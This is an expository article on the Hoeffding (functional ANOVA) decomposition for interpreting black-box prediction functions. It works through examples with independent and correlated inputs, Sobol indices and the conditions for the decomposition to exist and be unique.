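# Explaining a black-box predictor by its Hoeffding (functional ANOVA) decomposition

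## What it means to split a prediction function into parts

The Hoeffding decomposition writes a function of several inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair of inputs, of each triple, and so on up to all the inputs together. Statisticians also call it functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance they have long applied to tables of experimental results. In machine learning, its main use is to explain black-box models, which return an output for any input but are too large or complicated for a person to read, as a model made of thousands of decision trees may be. If a dozen curves and a few two-way tables describe most of what the model computes, a person can plot and examine them.

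The decomposition splits the prediction function, which is the fitted model seen as a function from input values to an output number. It uses neither the learning algorithm nor the accuracy of the predictions, so a poor model has a decomposition just as exact as a good one's. The function need not come from machine learning. In *Sobol' Indices*, Art Owen (2016) lists the lift and drag of an aircraft wing and the predicted effects of a malaria programme among the functions that people want to understand this way. Owen observes that there is usually no formula to inspect, only code.

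### A small prediction function

Owen's example is a table of hypothetical potato yields, in kilograms, for three fertilizer levels (F1 to F3) and four varieties (V1 to V4). The table can also serve as a small prediction function that takes a fertilizer and a variety and returns the yield. Each cell below shows the yield and, in brackets, the part of it due to the interaction.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Main effect of fertilizer |
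|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 109.0 (+0.1) | 110.9 (−4.5) | 94.2 (+1.8) | 125.9 (+2.6) | −13.0 |
| F2 | 104.9 (−10.6) | 113.4 (−8.6) | 110.1 (+11.1) | 138.0 (+8.1) | −6.4 |
| F3 | 151.8 (+10.5) | 160.9 (+13.1) | 111.9 (−12.9) | 145.0 (−10.7) | +19.4 |
| Main effect of variety | −1.1 | +5.4 | −17.6 | +13.3 | constant: 123.0 |

The constant is the average of the twelve yields, 123.0. The four yields under F3 average 142.4, which is 19.4 above the constant, so the main effect of fertilizer at F3 is +19.4. Subtracting the constant from each variety's average gives the main effects of variety. For F3 with V2, the constant and the two main effects add up to 123.0 + 19.4 + 5.4 = 147.8, but the yield is 160.9, so the interaction is the remaining 13.1.

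The correction is large because the effect of the fertilizer depends on the variety. Moving from F2 to F3 raises the yield of variety V1 from 104.9 to 151.8, but that of V3 only from 110.1 to 111.9. Adding a fertilizer score to a variety score can't produce both changes, because switching fertilizers would then change both yields by the same amount.

For a function $f$ of $d$ inputs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$, the general form of the split is

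$$f(X) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_S(X_S).$$

Here $S$ runs over every subset of the inputs, including the empty set $\emptyset$, and $X_S$ denotes the inputs in $S$. Each $f_S$ is a component. A component of one input is a main effect, and a component that depends jointly on two or more inputs is an interaction. Each component is a function, whereas an attribution method such as SHAP gives each input a single number for one prediction.

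A model with $d$ inputs has $2^d$ components, one for each subset of the inputs. With ten inputs there are 1,024, including 45 for pairs and 120 for triples, which is more than anyone will read. The decomposition is useful in practice when the components that involve many inputs are small, and there is some evidence that they often are. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found across their datasets and model classes that components of one and two inputs often captured most of the variance in the model's output.

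### Averages, variance and correlation

The components are built from averages, which depend on how often each combination of inputs occurs. The reference distribution specifies those frequencies. In the potato example, we assume all twelve combinations are equally likely.

The expectation of a quantity, written $E$, is its probability-weighted average over the reference distribution. For the potatoes, $E[f] = 123.0$. A conditional expectation averages over only the cases that meet a condition. For example, the average for fertilizer F3 is $E[f \mid X_1 = \text{F3}] = 142.4$. If the value of $X_1$ is not fixed, $E[f \mid X_1]$ is a function of $X_1$, with one average for each fertilizer. A main effect is a function of this kind minus the constant $E[f]$.

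Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of a quantity from its expectation. The yields have a variance of 405.4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 20 kilograms.

Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Fertilizer and variety are independent here because every variety occurs equally often with every fertilizer. In a table of employees, age and years of work experience are not independent. Correlation is a narrower notion that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is the average product of their deviations from their expectations, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

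Two quantities $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal when $E[UV] = 0$. If at least one of them has expectation zero, this is the same as being uncorrelated. The term comes from geometry, where orthogonal vectors are perpendicular. Pythagoras' theorem carries over with $E[U^2]$ as the squared length of $U$, so orthogonal quantities satisfy $E[(U+V)^2] = E[U^2] + E[V^2]$.

Orthogonal components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. *Theory of Standard fANOVA*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich's Interpretable Machine Learning, wrongly describes them as "mutually independent and uncorrelated". In the potato table, the correlation between the main effect of fertilizer and the interaction is exactly zero. Yet the interaction stays between −4.5 and +2.6 under F1 and ranges from −12.9 to +13.1 under F3, so knowing the fertilizer effect changes the range of values to expect for the interaction.

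### One function, four sets of tables

Nothing in the sum over subsets forces the potato split to be the one above. Add 5 to every fertilizer effect, take 5 off the constant, and every prediction stays the same. That particular freedom is fairly harmless, since the differences between fertilizers survive it. The freedom to shift values between main effects and interactions does more damage. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this with two Boolean inputs, which take only the values 0 and 1, and four versions of one model. With the signs arranged so that the outputs agree, the versions are these:

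| Version | Constant | Effect of each input, at 0 and at 1 | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| b | −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, +1, +1, +1 |
| c | −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, +0.5, +0.5, 0 |
| d | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 |

Every row computes the same function, which equals −0.25 when the inputs are equal and +0.25 when they differ. In version (a), for instance, the inputs (1,1) give 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.25.

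Anyone who plotted the parts would describe the model very differently depending on which split they used. In (a), each input appears to raise the output, with a heavy penalty when both equal 1, so the interaction has the pattern of a logical AND. In (b), each input appears to lower the output, with a bonus when at least one equals 1, which is the pattern of a logical OR. Under (c) and (d), neither input has any effect of its own. If the first input were a medical treatment, a reader would call it helpful under (a) and harmful under (b), and no amount of data about the model's outputs could determine which split to choose.

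Lengerich and colleagues point out that reluctance, the principle of preferring main effects over interactions, rules out (c) and (d) but gives no basis for choosing between (a) and (b). This leaves two versions that contradict each other about the main effects, even though the two it rules out agree about them.

The same problem arises with continuous inputs. As written, the function $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ has a main effect for each input and an interaction, the product $X_1X_2$. But the function also equals $(X_1+1)(X_2+1) - 1$, which has an interaction and no main effects. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second. An analyst who fits such a model will get definite coefficients, but they depend on the earlier, seemingly harmless choice to write the product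 as $X_1X_2$.

### The rule for independent inputs

When the inputs are independent, and $f$ has a finite variance, one formula gives every component:

$$f_S(X_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, E[f(X) \mid X_T].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$, and $T$ runs over all subsets of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself. The term $E[f(X) \mid X_T]$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $T$ have known values and the others vary. This term is added when $T$ equals $S$, subtracted when $T$ lacks one input of $S$, added when it lacks two, and so on.

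For the empty set there is a single term, the overall mean. For one input and for two, the formula reads

$$f_1 = E[f \mid X_1] - E[f],$$

$$f_{12} = E[f \mid X_1, X_2] - E[f \mid X_1] - E[f \mid X_2] + E[f].$$

The last term adds the overall mean back because each of the two one-input averages contains it, so subtracting both averages removes it twice. For F3 with V2, this gives 160.9 − 142.4 − 128.4 + 123.0 = 13.1, the value in the table.

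Owen presents the same rule recursively, averaging out the inputs not in $S$ and then subtracting the components of all strict subsets of $S$. When $S$ contains three inputs, this means subtracting the constant, three main effects and three pair interactions. Expanding these subtractions gives the alternating sum again. The decomposition also has other names. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) gives functional ANOVA and HDMR (high-dimensional model representation) as synonyms, and *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) calls it the Efron-Stein decomposition.

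The rule is a good one because each component it produces averages to zero over any one of its inputs when the others are held fixed. To see why, call the input being averaged over $j$ and pair the terms of the alternating sum, matching each set $T$ that lacks $j$ with $T \cup \{j\}$. The two terms in a pair have opposite signs. Because $X_j$ is independent of the other inputs, averaging over it turns the term with $j$ into the term without it, so the pair cancels.

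In the potato table this is visible at once: the bracketed numbers add up to zero along every row and down every column.

An interaction with this property is a pure interaction. No function of fewer inputs could take over any part of it. Version (a) of the Boolean model fails the test. With the first input at 1, its interaction values are 0 and −1, which average −0.5, and one could move that −0.5 into the first input's main effect without altering any prediction. (Purification is the systematic version of that move.)

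The zero-average condition also removes the ambiguity because, according to the Munich slides, only this split satisfies it. In any such split, averaging $f$ with the inputs in $S$ fixed makes every component that involves an input outside $S$ zero, so $E[f \mid X_S]$ equals the sum of the components $f_T$ with $T$ inside $S$. This equation determines the constant when $S$ is empty. It then determines each main effect when $S$ is a single input, because the constant is already known, and the pairs and triples follow in the same way.

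Any two different components $f_S$ and $f_R$ are also orthogonal, meaning that $E[f_S f_R] = 0$. Because the sets $S$ and $R$ differ, some input $j$ belongs to only one of them, which we can take to be $S$. If we hold the other inputs fixed and average the product $f_S f_R$ over $X_j$, $f_R$ does not change and $f_S$ averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. This is true for any fixed values of the other inputs, so the overall expectation is also zero. The argument covers a main effect and an interaction that includes the same input, as well as two interactions with one input in common.

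The variances now add up. Subtract the constant from $f$, square the sum of the remaining components and take the expectation. The result contains the square of each component and the product of every two different ones, and all the products have expectation zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \mathrm{Var}(f_S).$$

For the potatoes, the variance of 405.4 is the sum of 195.4 for fertilizer, 129.3 for variety and 80.7 for the interaction.

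### AND, OR and exclusive or

The logical AND of two bits returns 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the bits are independent and fair, each of the four combinations has probability one quarter, and the overall mean is 0.25. When the first bit is 1, the output is 1 half the time, so the conditional expectation is 0.5 and the main effect is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. When the first bit is 0, the output is always 0, so the main effect is −0.25. The second bit has the same main effects. The interaction at (1,1) is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25, and the same formula gives the interaction at the other three combinations.

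| Inputs | Constant | Effect of $X_1$ | Effect of $X_2$ | Interaction | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

Each component other than the constant is always either 0.25 or −0.25, so each has the same variance, 0.25² = 0.0625. The three variances add up to 0.1875, which is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise (0.25 × 0.75).

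Main effects account for two thirds of the variance of AND, even though AND is the textbook case of inputs acting together, because each bit alone is informative about the output. If the first bit is 0, the output must be 0, and if it is 1, the probability that the output is 1 rises from a quarter to a half. The interaction contains only what remains after the separate effect of each bit is removed.

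OR returns 1 when at least one bit is 1, so it equals $X_1 + X_2$ minus AND. The sum $X_1 + X_2$ has no interaction, so OR has the interaction of AND with the sign reversed, which is −0.25 when the bits are equal and +0.25 when they differ. The constant is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Each main effect is ±0.5 from the sum less ±0.25 from AND, which leaves ±0.25, the same as for AND. The interactions have opposite signs because setting both bits to 1 raises AND by more than their separate effects would suggest, while in OR the second bit adds nothing once the first is 1.

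Exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are fair and independent, the output is 1 half the time for each value of either bit, so both main effects are zero. The constant is 0.5, and the interaction, which is ±0.5, accounts for all the variance. Lengerich and colleagues describe AND and OR as XOR with main effects added. The function behind their four tables is also XOR, halved and shifted to have mean zero. With fair independent bits, its average is still zero when either input is held fixed, so only version (d) is the Hoeffding decomposition.

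The same method resolves the ambiguity in the product $X_1X_2$ of two continuous inputs. If the inputs are independent with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the pure interaction is $(X_1-\mu_1)(X_2-\mu_2)$, and the rest of the product goes into the constant and the main effects. If both means are zero and both variances are one, $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ is already decomposed, and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance.

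### Sobol indices

A component's Sobol index is its variance divided by the variance of $f$. In the potato model, the indices are 48% for fertilizer, 32% for variety and 20% for their interaction. The indices are never negative, and they sum to 1 because the component variances add up to the variance of $f$. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) proposes using them to rank inputs, to find inputs that can be held fixed, and to decide which interactions to drop.

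Ranking inputs by their main effects alone can mislead. In XOR, both main effects have index 0, although the output depends entirely on the two bits. Sobol' describes a less artificial case, a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If both main effects are small and the interaction is large, this indicates that compounds containing both elements matter. An input's total index accounts for interactions by summing the indices of every component that includes the input. Each bit of XOR has a total index of 1. Each bit of AND has a main-effect index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because every interaction counts once for each of its inputs.

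Sobol' gives a larger example in which the indices shrink quickly as more inputs interact. The function is a product of eight one-input functions, two of which vary between 0 and 2 and six between 0.75 and 1.25. The two strong inputs have main-effect indices of 0.329 each, the six weak ones have 0.021 each, and the interaction of the strong pair has 0.110. No interaction of three inputs exceeds about 0.002. Although the function has 256 components, the eight main effects account for 78% of its variance, and main effects and pairs account for 98%. Sobol' also proves that if one keeps only the components up to some number of inputs, the squared error, as a fraction of the variance of $f$, equals the sum of the indices left out. Describing this product with curves and two-way tables would therefore miss about 2% of its variance.

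An index describes the function over the whole reference distribution, and the effects behind a single prediction can have quite different relative sizes. The Munich slides give the example $f = 2 + x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_1x_2$, with both inputs running over the whole numbers from −10 to 10. At $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 10$, the prediction of −23 splits into a constant of 2, main effects of −11.67 and −63.33, and an interaction of +50. The two main effects have the same index, about 31%, although at this point the second is more than five times the size of the first.

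### Origins

Wassily Hoeffding studied the variance of U-statistics in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). A U-statistic averages one function over every way of choosing a few observations from a sample of independent ones. The decomposition's name comes from that paper, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hoeffding decomposition*. Ilya Sobol' reached the same result in 1969 through numerical integration and later made it a tool of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. Stone, in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994), and Giles Hooker, in 2007, extended the decomposition to dependent inputs, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026). The extension uses a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires a component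 to be uncorrelated only with functions of fewer of its own inputs. A change was necessary because, as Ferrere and colleagues note, the alternating sum of conditional expectations no longer isolates pure interactions when inputs are dependent.

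## Defining pure effects when inputs are correlated

Most tabular datasets contain correlated inputs, such as floor area and number of rooms. The alternating sum of conditional expectations then still gives components that add up to the prediction function, but they no longer describe it well. This happens even when the model only adds two inputs.

### Where the formula for independent inputs fails

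Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard Gaussian inputs (normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1) with correlation $r$. For such a pair, knowing $X_1$ moves the expectation of $X_2$ from 0 to $rX_1$. If $f = X_1 + X_2$, the average prediction for a known $X_1$ is therefore $X_1 + rX_1$, and the formula returns

$$f_1 = (1+r)X_1, \qquad f_2 = (1+r)X_2, \qquad f_{12} = -r(X_1+X_2).$$

With $r = 0.5$ and both inputs equal to 1, the prediction of 2 splits into two main effects of 1.5 each and an interaction of −1, although nothing in the function corresponds to that −1. Each main effect includes what can be predicted from its input about the other input, so the two sum to 3, and the interaction term has to cancel the excess.

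The error is large at $r = 0.5$. The function has variance 3, but its three components have variances 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 5.25. The spurious interaction has a correlation of −0.87 with each main effect.

The result is worse for the even simpler function $f = X_2$. The model ignores $X_1$, yet the formula gives $X_1$ a main effect of $rX_1$ and adds an interaction of $-rX_1$. The two cancel in every prediction, but a plot of the main effects would show a sloping line for $X_1$. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out a larger case with six standard Gaussian inputs, each pair with correlation 0.5. The function is $\sin(2\pi X_1) + X_1X_2 + X_3X_4$, which does not use $X_5$ or $X_6$. Conditional averages still give each of these two inputs a main effect very close to $0.5(x^2-1)$, and all 64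 subsets of inputs get a nonzero component.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

The replacement keeps the sum over subsets but selects the components by hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be orthogonal only to functions of proper subsets of its own inputs. That is, $E[f_S(X_S)\,h(X_T)] = 0$ for every proper subset $T$ of $S$ and every function $h$ with finite variance. Since $T$ can be empty, every component except the constant has mean zero.

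Hooker turned this condition into a definition for black-box functions in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007). The components are the functions $g_S$ that minimise

$$E\Big[\Big(f(X) - \sum_{S} g_S(X_S)\Big)^2\Big]$$

subject to hierarchical orthogonality. When the sum includes every subset, it can reproduce $f$ exactly and the minimum is zero, so the constraints alone decide between the many exact splits. The condition itself is older: Ferrere and colleagues trace it to Stone and note that Huang made it explicit in 1998. Hooker's reason for weighting the squared error by the input distribution was practical. With dependent inputs, the usual diagnostics put too much emphasis on how the function behaves where data almost never fall, and a machine learning model may extrapolate badly there.

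As written, the constraint covers infinitely many functions $h$ for each subset. Hooker's Lemma 4.1, which Bénard uses to simplify the constraints, reduces it to one condition per input:

$$E[f_S(X_S) \mid X_{S\setminus\{j\}}] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in S.$$

Each component must average to zero over any one of its inputs when its other inputs are held fixed. A component with ten inputs therefore needs only ten conditions, one per input, instead of one for each of the 1,023 strict subsets of those inputs.

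To prove this, suppose all the conditions hold. Any strict subset $T$ of $S$ lacks at least one input $j$ of $S$. Averaging $f_S$ first over $X_j$ gives zero, and averaging that over the other inputs $T$ lacks still gives zero, so $E[f_S \mid X_T] = 0$. Any function $h(X_T)$ is constant given $X_T$, so $E[f_S h]$ is also zero. Conversely, suppose $f_S$ is uncorrelated with every function of fewer inputs. One such function is $h = E[f_S \mid X_{S\setminus\{j\}}]$. Then $E[h^2] = E[f_S h] = 0$, so $h$ is zero.

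For independent inputs, this condition made the interactions in the potato table add up to zero along every row and column. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) calls this version the strong annihilating condition. Its average over $X_j$ uses the same frequencies whatever values the other inputs take. The version for dependent inputs, called the weak annihilating condition, uses the frequencies of $X_j$ given the values of the component's other inputs.

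Under these conditions, the sum $X_1 + X_2$ decomposes into main effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with no interaction, at any correlation. When $f = X_2$, the main effect of $X_1$ is zero. More generally, a component is zero whenever simpler components can reproduce the function without it.

### AND with dependent bits

The logical AND of two bits illustrates the new rule and is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose each bit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two agree 80% of the time. Then (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 0.4 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 0.1 each.

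| Inputs | Probability | Constant | Effect of $X_1$ | Effect of $X_2$ | Interaction | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.1 | 1 |

If the first bit is 0, the second is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, so the interaction averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. It also averages zero under the other three conditions. The unweighted average of +0.1 and −0.4 is not zero, so this table would fail the test for independent inputs.

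The main effects happen to be the same as for independent bits, but the interaction is smaller. It accounts for a sixth of the variance (0.04 out of 0.24), compared with a third when the bits were independent.

### Solving for the components together

For independent inputs one can find the components in order: the constant, then each main effect, then the pairs. Dependence removes that convenience. With two inputs, averaging the whole decomposition for a known $X_1$ makes the interaction vanish, but the other main effect survives:

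$$E[f \mid X_1] - E[f] = f_1(X_1) + E[f_2(X_2) \mid X_1],$$

$$E[f \mid X_2] - E[f] = f_2(X_2) + E[f_1(X_1) \mid X_2].$$

Each main effect appears in the equation for the other, so we have to solve for both at once. The interaction is then whatever remains of $f$. With three inputs, the equation for $f_1$ also involves $f_3$ and the interaction $f_{23}$. Neither is a function of $X_1$, but $X_1$ may help to predict both.

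Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, solve the two-input equations by alternating between them. They start with $f_2 = 0$, compute $f_1$ from the first equation, substitute it into the second to get a new $f_2$, and repeat. For $X_1 + X_2$ with $r = 0.5$, the first step gives a coefficient of 1.5 for $X_1$. The next three steps give 0.75 for $X_2$, 1.125 for $X_1$ and 0.9375 for $X_2$, and both coefficients approach the correct value of 1. Each step in this example multiplies the error by $-r$, so the procedure is slow when the correlation is strong. At $r = 0.9$, it takes 22 steps to reduce the error tenfold. The formula for independent inputs solves each equation with the other main effect set to zero, which gives 1.5 for both coefficients when $r = 0.5$.

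### The product of two correlated inputs

The product $f = X_1X_2$ is the standard example of an interaction, and with the same standard Gaussian inputs as before, the two equations have an exact solution. The mean of the product is the correlation, so the constant is $r$. Given $X_1$, the expectation of $X_2$ is $rX_1$, so the average prediction is $rX_1^2$. Subtracting the constant gives the left-hand side of the first equation, $r(X_1^2 - 1)$.

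This suggests main effects of the form $a(x^2-1)$, with the same number $a$ for both inputs because the function treats them alike. To test the guess we need the average of $X_2^2 - 1$ when $X_1$ is known. Given $X_1$, the input $X_2$ has mean $rX_1$ and variance $1-r^2$, so its square has expectation $r^2X_1^2 + 1 - r^2$. Subtracting 1 leaves $r^2(X_1^2-1)$. The first equation becomes

$$r(X_1^2-1) = a(X_1^2-1) + a\,r^2(X_1^2-1),$$

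which gives $a = r/(1+r^2)$. The second equation gives the same value. The components are

$$f_i = \frac{r}{1+r^2}(X_i^2-1), \qquad f_{12} = X_1X_2 - \frac{r}{1+r^2}(X_1^2+X_2^2) + \frac{r(1-r^2)}{1+r^2},$$

in agreement with the formulas that Bénard gives for the two products in the six-input example.

The variance of the product is $1+r^2$. Each main effect has variance $2a^2$, and the covariance between the two (the average product of their deviations from their means) is $2a^2r^2$. Their sum therefore has variance $4a^2(1+r^2) = 4r^2/(1+r^2)$. The interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects, so its variance is the difference:

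$$1 + r^2 - \frac{4r^2}{1+r^2} = \frac{(1-r^2)^2}{1+r^2}.$$

Dividing by $1+r^2$ gives the interaction's share of the variance, $(1-r^2)^2/(1+r^2)^2$. The table also splits the prediction at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, which is 4 in every row.

| $r$ | Each main effect | Interaction's share of variance | Constant + main effects + interaction at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 |
| 0.5 | $0.4(x^2-1)$ | 36% | 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.1 |
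| 0.9 | $0.497(x^2-1)$ | 1.1% | 0.9 + 1.49 + 1.49 + 0.12 |
| −0.5 | $-0.4(x^2-1)$ | 36% | −0.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 6.9 |

The function is still $x_1x_2$, and only the distribution of the inputs has changed. When the inputs are strongly correlated, they are nearly equal, so their product is close to the square of either. The product equals $\frac12(x_1^2+x_2^2) - \frac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, and the last term is then almost always small. Lengerich and colleagues define pure interaction effects in terms of variance in the outcome, which depends on the distribution of the inputs as much as on the function.

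A plot of a main effect therefore describes the model and the data together. The curve for $X_1$ is a U when $r = 0.5$, the same U upside down when $r = -0.5$, and flat when $r = 0$. An analyst who saw these plots without the correlations might well conclude that they came from three different models. This dependence on the data matters particularly when someone uses a decomposition to explain why two groups have different average outcomes. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that widely used decompositions, including functional ANOVA, can assign such a difference to the wrong inputs.

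An interaction with a small share of the variance can still be large at some inputs. At $r = 0.9$ and the inputs (2, −2), the prediction is −4 and the interaction is −7.9. Such points add almost nothing to the variance because the two inputs practically never differ by 4, which is about nine standard deviations of their difference. If the model is later used on data that contain such points, curves for the two inputs will predict its output very badly.

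### Variances that no longer add up

Hierarchical orthogonality requires a pair interaction to be uncorrelated with the main effects of its two inputs. Two main effects may be correlated with each other, because neither one's inputs include the other's. With three inputs, there are seven components besides the constant, which form 21 pairs. In 12 of these pairs, one component's inputs include all of the other's, so the two are uncorrelated. The components in the other nine pairs, such as two main effects, two pair interactions, or $f_{12}$ and $f_3$, may be correlated.

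One might want to demand full orthogonality anyway, but there is no freedom left with which to achieve it. For $X_1+X_2$ the conditions already determine the main effects as $X_1$ and $X_2$, and those have correlation $r$ because the inputs do. The variance of the function then contains covariance terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{S\neq\emptyset} \mathrm{Var}(f_S) + \sum_{S \neq R} \mathrm{Cov}(f_S, f_R),$$

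where the last sum counts each pair in both orders and only pairs in which neither set contains the other can contribute.

Chastaing and colleagues extend the Sobol index by adding each component's covariances with the other components to its variance, then dividing the sum by the variance of $f$. These indices again sum to 1. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) reports the two parts separately, as a structural contribution (the variance) and a correlative contribution (the covariances). For the Gaussian product at $r = 0.5$, each main effect contributes 25.6% of the variance structurally and 6.4% through correlation, and the interaction contributes the other 36%.

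Reporting the variance and covariance parts separately is safer, because covariances can be negative. For example, $f = X_1 + 2X_2$ with $r = -0.5$ has variance 3. The main effect of $X_1$ has variance 1 and its covariance with the other main effect is −1, so the combined index of $X_1$ is zero even though $f$ depends on $X_1$. If the coefficient on $X_2$ were 4 instead of 2, the index of $X_1$ would be negative.

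Chastaing and colleagues tested their indices on $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, in 50 simulations of 1,000 observations each. They drew the inputs from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. With probability 0.2 the inputs were independent with variance 1, and otherwise they had variance 0.5 and covariance 0.4. Estimates of the classical indices summed to about 1.7. Estimates of the new indices were 0.42 and 0.41 for the main effects and 0.17 for the interaction. The paper gives the exact values as 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22.

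The paper attributes the gap in the interaction to estimation error, but its supposedly exact values are wrong. It computes them by taking the interaction to be $X_1X_2$ minus its mean, which is not pure for these inputs. When $X_1$ is far from zero, $X_2$ tends to have the same sign, so the average of the product given $X_1$ is higher. Moving only the quadratic part of this dependence into the main effects lowers the interaction's share to 0.17, the value obtained in the simulations.

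Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose an index that measures the interaction on independent inputs with the same individual distributions as the real ones. On this index, the Gaussian product is all interaction at every value of $r$. At $r = 0.5$, the figures of 36% and 100% are both correct. The 36% is the share of the model's variation on the actual data that no sum of one-input curves can reproduce, and the 100% describes how the formula combines its inputs when they are independent.

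### When the decomposition exists and is unique

For some input distributions, the decomposition is not unique. Suppose two inputs are uniformly distributed over two separate squares, so that either both lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 2 and 3. Let the function be −1 in the lower square and +1 in the upper one. Since either input alone is enough to identify the square, the function could be a main effect of $X_1$, a main effect of $X_2$, or half of each. Every version satisfies hierarchical orthogonality, even though neither input determines the other and their correlation is 0.92.

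The theorem of Stone and Hooker excludes such cases by requiring the inputs to fill a box, so that each input has its own range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. The joint density, which measures how tightly probability is packed around each point, must also stay between two positive constants on the box. The lower bound rules out empty regions, including the gaps between the two squares, and the upper bound rules out unlimited concentrations of probability, such as along the line where two inputs are equal. Under these conditions, every function with finite variance has exactly one decomposition.

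*A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* states that Hooker required the support to be grid-closed, meaning that from any possible point, one can move along each coordinate and reach another possible point. The two squares satisfy this requirement, so it is not sufficient, and the essential condition is the bounds on the density.

Requiring a box excludes Gaussian inputs, which have no limits. Chastaing and colleagues replace the fixed bounds with a comparison. For every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, $S$ and the rest $S^c$, the joint density must satisfy

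$$p(x) \geq M\, p_S(x_S)\, p_{S^c}(x_{S^c})$$

for some fixed $M$ greater than zero. The product on the right is the density that the inputs would have if the groups were independent. The condition thus rules out combinations that dependence makes impossible, or rarer than independence would by an unlimited factor. With two inputs it has an intuitive equivalent: one could generate the data by drawing the inputs independently with probability $M$, and otherwise from some other distribution with the same individual frequencies. The mixture in their simulation meets the condition because of its independent part.

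Two correlated Gaussian inputs don't meet this condition. With $r = 0.5$, the combination (3, −3) is about 7,000 times rarer than it would be under independence, and the factor grows without limit farther out in that direction. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. The proof relies on an inequality that limits how much large components can cancel one another, but for two inputs and $M = 0.2$, it allows the components' mean squares to sum to about 850 times the function's mean square.

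Il Idrissi and colleagues use two conditions of a different kind, which the Gaussian pair satisfies. One of them, non-perfect functional dependence, requires that anything we can work out exactly from each of two groups of inputs on its own can also be worked out from the inputs the groups share. This rules out inputs that record the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also rules out the two squares, because each input alone determines which square the point is in, although the groups $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ share no inputs.

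Inputs that lie on a sphere also violate the condition. If the squares of $d$ inputs always sum to 1, the main effects $X_i^2 - 1/d$ sum to zero, so adding all of them to any decomposition leaves its predictions unchanged. *Sensitivity Analysis on the Sphere and a Spherical ANOVA Decomposition* (2025) reports that the decomposition loses its clear form on a high-dimensional sphere.

Non-degenerate stochastic dependence rules out near copies. The maximal correlation between two groups of inputs is the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing whatever depends only on the inputs they share. Il Idrissi and colleagues put the negatives of these maximal correlations into a matrix with a row and a column for every subset of inputs and ones on the diagonal. They require the matrix to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are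 above zero. Every maximal correlation is then below 1, so no function of one group can come arbitrarily close to duplicating a function of another.

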